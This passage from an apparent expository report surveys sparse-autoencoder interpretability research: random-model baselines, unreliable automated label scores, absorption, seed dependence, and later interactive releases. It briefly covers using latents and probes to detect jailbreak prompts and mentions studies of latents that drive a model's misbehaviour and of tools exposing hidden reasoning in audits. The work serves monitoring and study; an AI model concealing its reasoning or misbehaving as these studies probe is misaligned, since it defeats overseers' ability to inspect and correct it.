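Even a precise label may describe the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on models that had never learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of public models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

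| Version | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | Used the weights from before training |
| Randomised throughout | Replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained lists of numbers that represent tokens on the way in and out |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave a token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared |

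In the first four versions, "bridge" enters the model as the same list of numbers every time. In the control, the list changes, so nothing in the model's activity can consistently stand for "bridge".

The team trained autoencoders of OpenAI's type on 100 million tokens, keeping the 32 largest activations at each token. They drew 100 random latents from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 explain them and score the explanations. Their main score was fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

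On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia size, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. This fits the earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could easily tell a random model from a trained one but used a model with a single layer. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text or changed the number of latents.

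Their examples help explain the result. One latent from a fully randomised model has top texts about Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Another, from a model that kept its embeddings, responds to the fragment "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the name of the writer Dovlatov. Other random models have latents for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". A visitor would find most of these pages readable and would probably label them better than Llama, which described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

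Random weights can produce such latents because words are already sparse: any one of them is absent from most sentences. If $\mathbf{z}$ lists which few concepts are present and the model's input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few concepts are still present, and an autoencoder can learn the new directions. A real network does more than multiply, but the team's small experiments suggest that a random network may preserve this structure or even strengthen it.

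Trained models do differ from random ones in how many different tokens a latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to a single token has a spread of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has a spread of about 3.3. The average spread rises with depth in trained Pythia models, but in random versions it is usually lower and doesn't rise. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had both a wide spread and a high score, whereas latents with a wide spread in the random versions tended to score badly.

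Visitors can apply this to a feature page by counting how many different words are shaded. The transit latent in Claude responds to passages about a railway bridge, an underwater tunnel and an aqueduct, which would be hard to explain in an untrained network. The GPT-4 latent for "academy" is much weaker evidence, because a random network could probably produce something similar. The latent may still be a real part of GPT-4, but the page doesn't show that.

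The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its later title focuses more narrowly on problems with the scores. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. That result is encouraging, but useful chess concepts needn't be rare in the way that words are, so random chess models may lack the structure that language provides.

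Fully randomising the autoencoder, rather than the model, does lower scores. When Paulo and colleagues gave a trained model, Gemma 2 9B, an autoencoder with entirely random directions, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained autoencoder. The partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested scored almost as well as normal ones, but some of their weights were still trained. So good scores seem to require an autoencoder that is at least partly trained, but not always a trained language model.

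### Explanations from strong and weak examples

Paulo and colleagues also measured how much worse explanations are when the model writing them sees only the top examples. They used more than 500 of the 131,000 latents in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short texts and wrote an explanation. A judge then applied the explanation to 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 texts on which the latent was inactive. The table gives median scores. For detection, the judge predicts which passages activate the latent, while embedding measures how similar each passage is to the explanation.

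| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from bands of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations from top examples were 0.02 to 0.04 lower on the first two scores and slightly higher on the third. The loss is modest, given that the middle half of latents ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 on fuzzing even with top examples alone. The averages don't show that these explanations were better at rejecting texts on which the latent was inactive but missed more of the weak activations.

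Two latents show how large the effect can be in either direction. Llama described one, based on its top examples, as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range showed that it was also active on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Including these raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The other latent's top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. Given random activations of the same latent, Llama produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored only 0.54.

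Weak examples are therefore useful for correcting a label, but they can also obscure a good one. A page that shows both weak and strong examples, marked by strength, lets the reader consider each kind separately. EleutherAI had earlier compared several sampling methods on GPT-2 and also found that explanations based on the top examples did worse than those based on examples from the whole range.

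A more recent study casts doubt on how much any single score can settle. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 latents per experiment. They changed one part of the scoring at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanation, or the explanation's wording. For each change, they estimated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

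$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance across repeated scores of the same latent. A value near 1 means that a latent keeps its score, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. When they drew new examples from the same collection, detection had a reliability of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. The highest reliability for any of their four scores was 0.35. Rewording the explanation lowered reliability much less, and detection stayed above 0.8 on both models.

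They also listed the ten highest-scoring latents under each condition. Two random lists of ten from 250 latents would share 0.4 latents on average. On three of the four scores, lists from two draws of the same collection shared about that many or fewer. But the average scores barely changed. On Pythia, for example, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across general web text, Wikipedia and computer code.

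The researchers sampled only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each collection, so many latents may have had few activating examples, and a larger sample might give steadier scores. Even with steady averages, the scores don't reliably compare whole autoencoders, because the scoring choices together accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder's design did. The results also undermine the use of a single score to pick out a few especially clear latents or to decide whether to trust a label.

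### Testing with new text

The experiments so far mostly test whether a label describes the texts that activate a latent. To test sensitivity, researchers can find or write other texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI did this for 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents, asking a language model to write ten texts for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the texts activated the latent. The result doesn't show whether the explanation was wrong, the latent was insensitive, or the language model writing the texts left out necessary context.

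Tian and colleagues avoid the first possibility by generating texts from examples rather than a label. Their main result is that a minority of clear latents fail to activate on most of the texts they should, and it comes from one autoencoder with a million latents. When they compared autoencoders of different widths on the same model, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with width in all seven designs they tried on smaller autoencoders.

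One known cause is absorption. If an autoencoder has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, it can activate fewer latents by switching off the mathematics latent whenever the algebra latent is active. The mathematics latent then misses a large part of mathematics, but its top examples would still be about mathematics. More latents create more opportunities for absorption.

The comparison between widths is imperfect because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 51% of latents from the narrower autoencoders and up to 79% from the widest. Interpretability scores wouldn't reveal low sensitivity, because their correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

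The test most relevant to the browsers used Claude 3 Sonnet itself. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published two months after the browser, searched existing text for the concepts of the four showcase latents. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. The team then checked whether the latent was active on at least one token in each highly rated snippet, which is a generous criterion.

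There were too few suitable snippets to test the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the other three latents mostly failed to activate on relevant text. The transit latent, 1M/3, did not activate anywhere in a discussion of ring roads and ways to build tunnels. The brain sciences latent did not activate on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres after injury, nor did the tourist attractions latent on one about Angkor Wat. All three passages were rated 9 or 10. 1M/3 is clearly not a single detector for transport links, though its page makes it easy to believe that Claude has one.

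Other latents covered more of the snippets but were usually less clearly about the subject. The most responsive latent for brain sciences seemed to be about experiments on human subjects, and the team couldn't interpret the one for transit. Tourist attractions had a better candidate, 1M/11480, which was active on every snippet rated 9 or above and responds to the history of such places. Someone who wants to monitor a subject would therefore have to check other latents besides the one with the most convincing page.

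Anthropic suggests that several latents may share a broad concept. For example, the team found one that is active very close to the word "brain", often where the showcase latent is inactive. But they couldn't account for every clear instance this way, and they say the autoencoder may be missing some of the information in Claude. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The labels may also be too broad for what the latents represent. If so, the test would be a poor measure of the latents but still a fair measure of the labels, which visitors see.

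### Latents that act on the output

Some latents look meaningless in their top activating examples because the pattern is in what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose input texts had no simple theme. When they increased its activation, the model produced words related to reputation. In a Pythia model, EleutherAI found a latent that was active on assorted function words and punctuation and made "she" and "her" more likely to come next.

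Paulo and colleagues tested this more widely by increasing latents' activations and measuring how well a short description predicted the effect on the output. Latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more predictable effects. This suggests another possible explanation for GPT-4's latent 5140, which seemed to mix God, doctors and the Admiralty. The texts might have little in common except the kind of word GPT-4 predicts next. A page that showed only input texts would make such a latent look like a failure of the autoencoder.

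### Which results apply to Claude and GPT-4

Low sensitivity probably affects both Claude's and GPT-4's latents. Anthropic has already found it in three of Claude's clearest ones. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell by about 0.07 when the number of latents grew about 16-fold, from 65,000 to a million. GPT-4's autoencoder is about 16 times larger still, so if the trend continued, its average would be around 0.79. That is a rough guess, because Gemma 2 2B is a far smaller model than GPT-4, and the test leaves out rare latents, which probably make up most of what a very large autoencoder adds.

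The difference between strong and weak examples also appears in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, judging by the Golden Gate Bridge chart and OpenAI's admission about random activations, but its size may differ. An autoencoder that discards more weak activations should leave fewer that don't fit a label based on top examples, and a better explainer than Llama might handle messier examples.

Only part of the BERT illusion is likely to apply to latents. Every BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so a top ten always exists, even in a collection that has nothing to do with the neuron. Latents are off most of the time, and their directions are learned in training. But the examples on their pages still depend on which texts were searched. Someone who knows Claude's latent 1M/80091 only from its public snippets of dialogue, and not from chats with Claude, is in the same position as someone who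 has seen neuron 221 only on Quora.

Automated scores vary when the same latents are scored repeatedly. This instability matters less for the four latents that Anthropic graded on about a thousand activations each than for a score based on a few dozen. It is a separate problem from variation between training runs, where another run would produce partly different latents.

The random-transformer result is the hardest to extend to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as Pythia grew, which suggests it could be smaller still in larger models, but the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia is probably far smaller than GPT-4. The objection doesn't apply to some individual latents, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A random network would have no way of linking the bridge's Greek, Chinese and Russian names, so that latent must reflect something Claude learned.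 The objection is stronger against average scores, because Anthropic compared 100 randomly chosen latents only with 100 neurons, and latents from a randomised copy of Claude could score much higher than the neurons did. To find out, Anthropic would have to train an autoencoder on such a copy and score its latents the same way.

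## What complete listings and public autoencoders let outsiders check

In October 2023, seven months before the Claude browser, Anthropic published a browser with a page for every latent in 90 autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues had trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting weights, and then trained the autoencoders, which have between 512 and 131,072 latents each. Anthropic kept the model private, so the 2023 browser is a good test of how much a complete listing adds by itself.

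### Every latent on a page

A page in the 2023 browser shows examples from different ranges of activation strength, a histogram of how often each strength occurs, and the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely to come next. Underlining marks the words that the model predicted better or worse when the researchers set the latent to zero. But the examples are only nine tokens long, so a latent that depends on text before the example could look meaningless.

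The histograms supply the counts that Huben wanted for Claude, so a reader can weight each bucket properly for any latent.

Visitors can also sort the latents by "random", as Bricken and colleagues suggest, and repeat the team's grading on a new sample. The grader scored 412 buckets from the 162 latents and neurons, each out of 14 points: up to 3 for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the highlighted tokens fit it, 3 for how well the output effects fit it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score for latents was 12.

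The new sample might contain a slightly lower share of interpretable latents, because the team excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents in the autoencoder they studied most. Of these, 168 were dead and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team could interpret almost none of these rarely active latents. If 80% of the remaining latents were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, about 71% of the whole autoencoder's latents would be interpretable.

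A complete listing also lets outsiders check claims that something is missing. Bricken and colleagues say they found no clear equivalent of the emotion neurons that other researchers had reported in a model trained on images and text. If a visitor searches the listing thoroughly and finds none either, that is evidence that these autoencoders lack one. A failed search of the Claude pages would be very little evidence, because the latent could be among the millions that Anthropic didn't show.

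Some latents make sense only when compared with related ones. Base64 is a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The team's smallest autoencoder has one latent for it, and the one with 4,096 latents has three. One of the three responds more to letters and another to digits, but the third had no obvious pattern until the team noticed that its strings decode to ordinary text. Anyone can check this by running the snippets through a standard decoder. In the team's test, the top examples for the third latent contained readable text when decoded, and those for the other two did not.

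The team also published a view that lists all the active latents for each token of 25 texts, so a visitor can see where a latent is off as well as where it is on. This is direct evidence about sensitivity, but only for the texts that Anthropic chose.

The listing includes latents from the copy of the model with shuffled weights. Automated scoring gave these a higher median than the real latents, which could mislead a reader who saw only the two medians. The pages show that the shuffled model has many single-token latents, which are easy for a language model to explain and predict.

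A researcher has since released sae_vis, an open-source tool that makes similar pages for other autoencoders. According to its PyPI page, it is based on Anthropic's published visualizer. Anyone with a model and an autoencoder can use it to search texts of their choice. This matters because the BERT experiments showed how much a unit's apparent meaning can depend on which texts are searched.

Outsiders didn't have Anthropic's model, so they could test the method but not the particular latents. Neel Nanda, whose comments Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model that was already public. A significant fraction of its latents were interpretable, so the main result seemed to hold. But more than half of all the latents were hardly ever active, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights. Nanda couldn't work out what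 they represented, and he released two autoencoders so that others could try.

### Adding the model

OpenAI's release for GPT-2 small includes everything needed to run new text through the model and its autoencoders. Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* (2024), for example, covers an autoencoder that takes the model's activity after its first layer as input and has 131,072 latents. It includes instructions for loading the autoencoder and pages for the latents. Google DeepMind made the same kind of release on a larger scale with Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and then with Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3.

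Neuronpedia hosts pages for both collections and for many others. On some of them, visitors can enter their own text and see how strongly a latent responds. They can also steer a model and adjust the strength. The site's search covers more than 50 million latents and other directions. The largest Claude autoencoder and the GPT-4 autoencoder have about that many latents combined, so size is a weak reason for not listing them all.

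Not every autoencoder on Neuronpedia can be tested live. Neuronpedia hasn't enabled live testing for an earlier set of GPT-2 small autoencoders that OpenAI made in December 2023, so visitors have to ask the site's team for it. If an autoencoder's weights are public, a user with some programming skill can run the test without the website.

Different groups also train autoencoders on the same public model. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists eight releases for that model, dated from December 2023 to November 2026. A reader who suspects that a latent is a quirk of OpenAI's training method can look for it in someone else's autoencoder.

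### Testing a label with new words

A latent from Gemma Scope shows how such a test works. Latent 6510, in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, appears to detect words that start with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined it closely. With live testing or the downloaded weights, anyone can follow the same steps:

1. Read the examples and write down a label, here "words that start with S".
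2. Enter a line of varied words that fit the label, including "short". Put a space before each word, because Gemma usually treats the space as part of the token.
3. Read the activation at each word. In the paper's example, 6510 is active on every word beginning with S except "short".
4. Look for latents that are active on "short". One of them is latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word.
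5. Change the label to something like "words that start with S, unless a latent for the particular word takes over", and test it on words that played no part in the revision.

The original label is still fairly good. Chanin and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines specificity $P$ and sensitivity $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Latent 6510 scores 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Someone who tested a few common words could easily miss the problem, so the choice of counterexamples matters a lot.

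Live testing can also make labels look worse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team point out that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, some of the latents that activate lack a clear explanation.

### Absorption

The failure on "short" could have been a random error, so Chanin and colleagues looked for the cause. They gave Gemma examples of words with their first letters, asked it for the first letter of "short", and set each active latent to zero in turn. Removing 1085 weakened the correct answer far more than removing any other latent. But once they had taken out the part of 1085's direction that represents "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect. The latent for "short" had therefore taken over supplying the information that the word starts with S.

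The training penalty on total activation explains why this happens. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short". Suppose both have length 1, they are at right angles, and the model's activity on "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$. An autoencoder could reproduce this perfectly in either of two ways:

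| Solution | Active latents | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $\mathbf{s}$ at 1 and $\mathbf{w}$ at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$ at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty, so training favours it, even though separate latents would be easier for a person to understand. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

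Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then let one direction appear only together with another, as "short" can appear only with "starts with S". This change alone made the latent for the general direction switch off whenever the specific one was present.

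The team then searched for the same pattern across all 26 letters in Gemma Scope's autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They compared the latents for each letter with a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's activity to recognise that letter. They counted a case of absorption when the probe classified a word correctly, all the main latents for the letter were off, and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption. The team also found it in autoencoders they trained on small Llama and Qwen models.

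The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent is only weakly active. The test also doesn't work in roughly the last third of Gemma 2 2B's layers, where the model has already moved the information to a different token. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a new autoencoder design.

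A browser alone could provide little more than a clue to absorption. If a snippet on 6510's page included "short" near another word starting with S, a careful reader might notice that "short" had no shading. Even a complete listing would leave the cause unclear, since the page for 1085 would show only forms of "short" and look ordinary. Readers can more easily spot a less harmful pattern, in which a concept splits neatly between latents. In another Gemma Scope autoencoder, one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L", and their top examples make this fairly obvious.

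### Different seeds, different latents

Public models also let researchers test whether a second training run would find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

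Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run has no special connection to latent 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs up all 32,768 latents to make the average similarity as high as possible. They measured the similarity of two directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

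A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) on both. Only 42% of latents met this standard. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

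Many of the unshared latents were poor, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 for detection. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of foreign words. Someone with only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no unit for these citations.

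The overlap between runs fell as autoencoders got larger and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders like OpenAI's than for the type Anthropic used, at the same level of sparsity. In earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of Anthropic's type on GPT-2, more than 90% of latents appeared in both runs. These results suggest that the GPT-4 autoencoder could depend heavily on its seed, because it is very large, uses TopK and stopped training early.

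Low overlap may be less of a problem than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run, across several models and autoencoder types. The stable latents accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reproduce the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, though, they covered parts of the model's activity that other runs also covered.

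Three latents in three dimensions show how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another finds

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3}\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right),\quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Both sets span the same space, but no latent in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two runs share no latents. The pages for the two sets could look quite different, and it would be wrong to treat either as the model's own list of concepts.

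A browser for a single autoencoder can't show whether its latents depend on the random seed. Anthropic's 2023 listing comes closer because it includes autoencoders from two copies of the model. For each latent in one, Bricken and colleagues found the latent in the other with the most similar activations, and the median correlation was 0.72. Visitors can compare such pairs, such as the two Arabic latents, whose correlation is 0.91. But the two copies of the model also had different seeds, so a latent without a counterpart could reflect a real difference between the models.

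Outsiders can misinterpret even public weights if they don't know how the publisher trained them. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Latents may therefore match between Gemma's layers partly because of the shared seed. Researchers can test this by training new autoencoders on the same public model with different seeds.

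### A comparison with simple probes

Readable latents would be especially valuable if they were good at detecting harmful requests. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, comparing latents with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are extra instructions meant to get round a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that weren't in the training set. The team expected latents to have an advantage here, because a detector built from a few meaningful units should be less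 likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

| Detector | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One latent | Failed to fit them | Not a useful detector | Not a useful detector |
| About 20 latents | Fitted them | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's approximation of the activity did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activity. This suggests the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information, so choosing better latents probably wouldn't have fixed the problem.

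The latents did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The team removed those differences before the main comparison, which was slightly unfair to the autoencoder because the probe might otherwise have relied on the brackets. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for this kind of flaw in datasets.

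Smith and colleagues' team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and other groups' disappointing ones. They still expect autoencoders to be useful for studying unexplained behaviour in models. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended and still lack a single good latent for it.

Even a complete browser could not have shown this result. Judging how well a latent labelled "harmful requests" detects such requests takes thousands of labelled prompts, including ones on which it does not activate, and a comparison with a probe on the same prompts, even if the latent's page looks excellent. Outsiders can repeat most of the experiment on Gemma, but they can't reproduce it exactly because some of the unfamiliar prompts came from an internal Google DeepMind dataset.

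### One recipe, two models

OpenAI used the same recipe to train autoencoders on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, so its paper is useful for comparing what outsiders can and can't rerun.

| Measurement | Results for GPT-2 small | Results for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction using the autoencoder's approximation | Detailed comparison of designs | A less certain comparison, and the equivalent-compute figure |
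| Best latent for each of 61 tasks | Autoencoders of many sizes and sparsities | Several autoencoders during training |
| Simple text patterns that predict a latent | Reported | Not reported |
| Text prediction using activations predicted from those patterns | Reported | Not reported |
| How widely removing a latent affects predictions | Reported | Not reported |
| Effect of choosing a different layer | Reported | Not reported |
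| Formula for error by number of latents and active latents | Not reported | Reported |

Outsiders can rerun the first column with the released weights, but they would need GPT-4 to rerun the second. Gao and colleagues say in a footnote that each result either looked similar on both kinds of model or came from only one. Readers shouldn't assume that a result holds for GPT-4 unless the paper reports it for GPT-4 specifically.

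The test of how widely a latent affects predictions is a good example of a result that only the smaller model supports. The team set a latent to zero and recorded the change $d_j$ in the model's score for every possible token at 16 positions. If there are $N$ changes in total, the share that the latent effectively affects is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\left(\sum_j |d_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

If removing the latent changes $m$ of the $N$ scores equally and leaves the rest alone, the measure equals $m/N$. Latents typically scored 10–14%, against 60% for the raw numbers in GPT-2's activity. The latents' much narrower effects are encouraging, although 10% of all possible tokens is still a lot. An outsider can repeat the test on another layer or with a different autoencoder, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it on GPT-4's latents.

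GPT-2 small may also be an easier case. Gao and colleagues thought most of its latents were interpretable even when judged from randomly sampled activations, which they don't claim for GPT-4. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. A successful rerun on GPT-2 small would be good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence of how well it worked on GPT-4.

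### Do small open models tell us about frontier ones?

A defender of the private browsers could reasonably object that most of these problems come from small models. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and most of the work on absorption used a model with two billion. A frontier model might represent concepts more cleanly, and its developer can afford to train better autoencoders.

Several of the trends suggest the opposite. Wider autoencoders had more absorption and less overlap between seeds, and the autoencoders for Claude and GPT-4 are far wider than any in those experiments. Absorption also has a cause that doesn't depend on model size, and large models presumably represent many pairs of concepts where one always comes with the other. Absorption would produce failures of sensitivity like those Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Anthropic hasn't shown that it caused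 them.

The objection is stronger against particular numbers. The 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B isn't an estimate for GPT-4, and spelling may be an unusually bad case for absorption because so many words have their own latents. Scores are also hard to compare across models, and Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) cautions that most of its measures are for comparing autoencoders on the same model. The comparison with probes is even harder to extend, since a larger model might have a clean latent for harmful intent. However, the linear probe was already nearly perfect on Gemma, so a latent had little room to beat it.

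Open releases also cover much larger models than they did in 2024. Neuronpedia now lists an autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Researchers could repeat the seed and absorption tests on that model to see whether the problems grow or shrink with model size. For GPT-4, OpenAI could train two modest autoencoders from different seeds and publish the percentage of latents they share. That percentage would reveal almost nothing about the model's weights.

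## Interactive pages released with later studies of proprietary models

In March 2025, Anthropic published interactive pages on Claude 3.5 Haiku that show much more than its 2024 browser. Three months later, OpenAI made much stronger claims about latents in GPT-4o than it had about those in GPT-4, but it printed examples for only a handful of them, whereas its GPT-4 viewer had 65,536 pages. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting findings about its newest models alongside an interactive page that covers only other companies' models.

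| | Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs (March 2025) | GPT-4o persona latents (June 2025) | Natural language autoencoders (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim about the private model | Particular internal steps lead to particular answers | A few latents strongly affect whether it misbehaves | English explanations of its activity expose hidden reasoning |
| What anyone can open | Graphs and thousands of latent pages | Ten labels and some printed examples | Case studies, plus an interactive page for public models |
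| How it was chosen | Prompts on which the method worked | The strongest ten of 1,000 candidates | Findings from audits |
| What outsiders can test on the private model | Labels, and how strongly nodes are linked | Whether labels fit the printed examples | Nothing inside the model |

### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

The 2024 pages show which texts activate a latent, but not how latents work together to produce an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic was selling at the time. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it could do by first working out that the state is Texas or by recalling a memorised answer. The paper concludes that it does some of both.

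Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates part of the model's computation. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will add to it. The transcoder has 30 million latents spread over all of Haiku's layers, so the pages cover more than one depth, unlike those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

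For a given prompt and answer, the team draws an attribution graph. The nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens, and the errors that the transcoder makes. The arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The weights of all the arrows into a latent add up to its input. The method treats the model's attention (the part that moves information between tokens) as fixed, so a graph doesn't explain why Haiku moved a piece of information.

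Clicking a latent in the graph opens its page. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the page shows the texts that activate the latent most, others that activate it less strongly, and the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. This is close to the 2024 format, but two of the four text collections now consist of conversations with chatbots. Readers therefore have a chance of recognising a latent that responds mainly to chat, which they didn't have with 1M/80091, the assistant latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

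The error nodes are another improvement on the Sonnet pages, which couldn't show what the autoencoder missed. A reader can see where an error node feeds into the answer and how strongly, although nobody can interpret the node itself.

Ameisen and colleagues also show 50 randomly sampled latents from each of the two models they study. The lack of such a sample was the most obvious gap in the 2024 browser. If a reader finds 40 of the 50 clear, the 95% interval for the true share of clear latents is about 67% to 89%. The Haiku sample comes from the first, middle and final layers, so an estimate from it might not hold for the layers in between.

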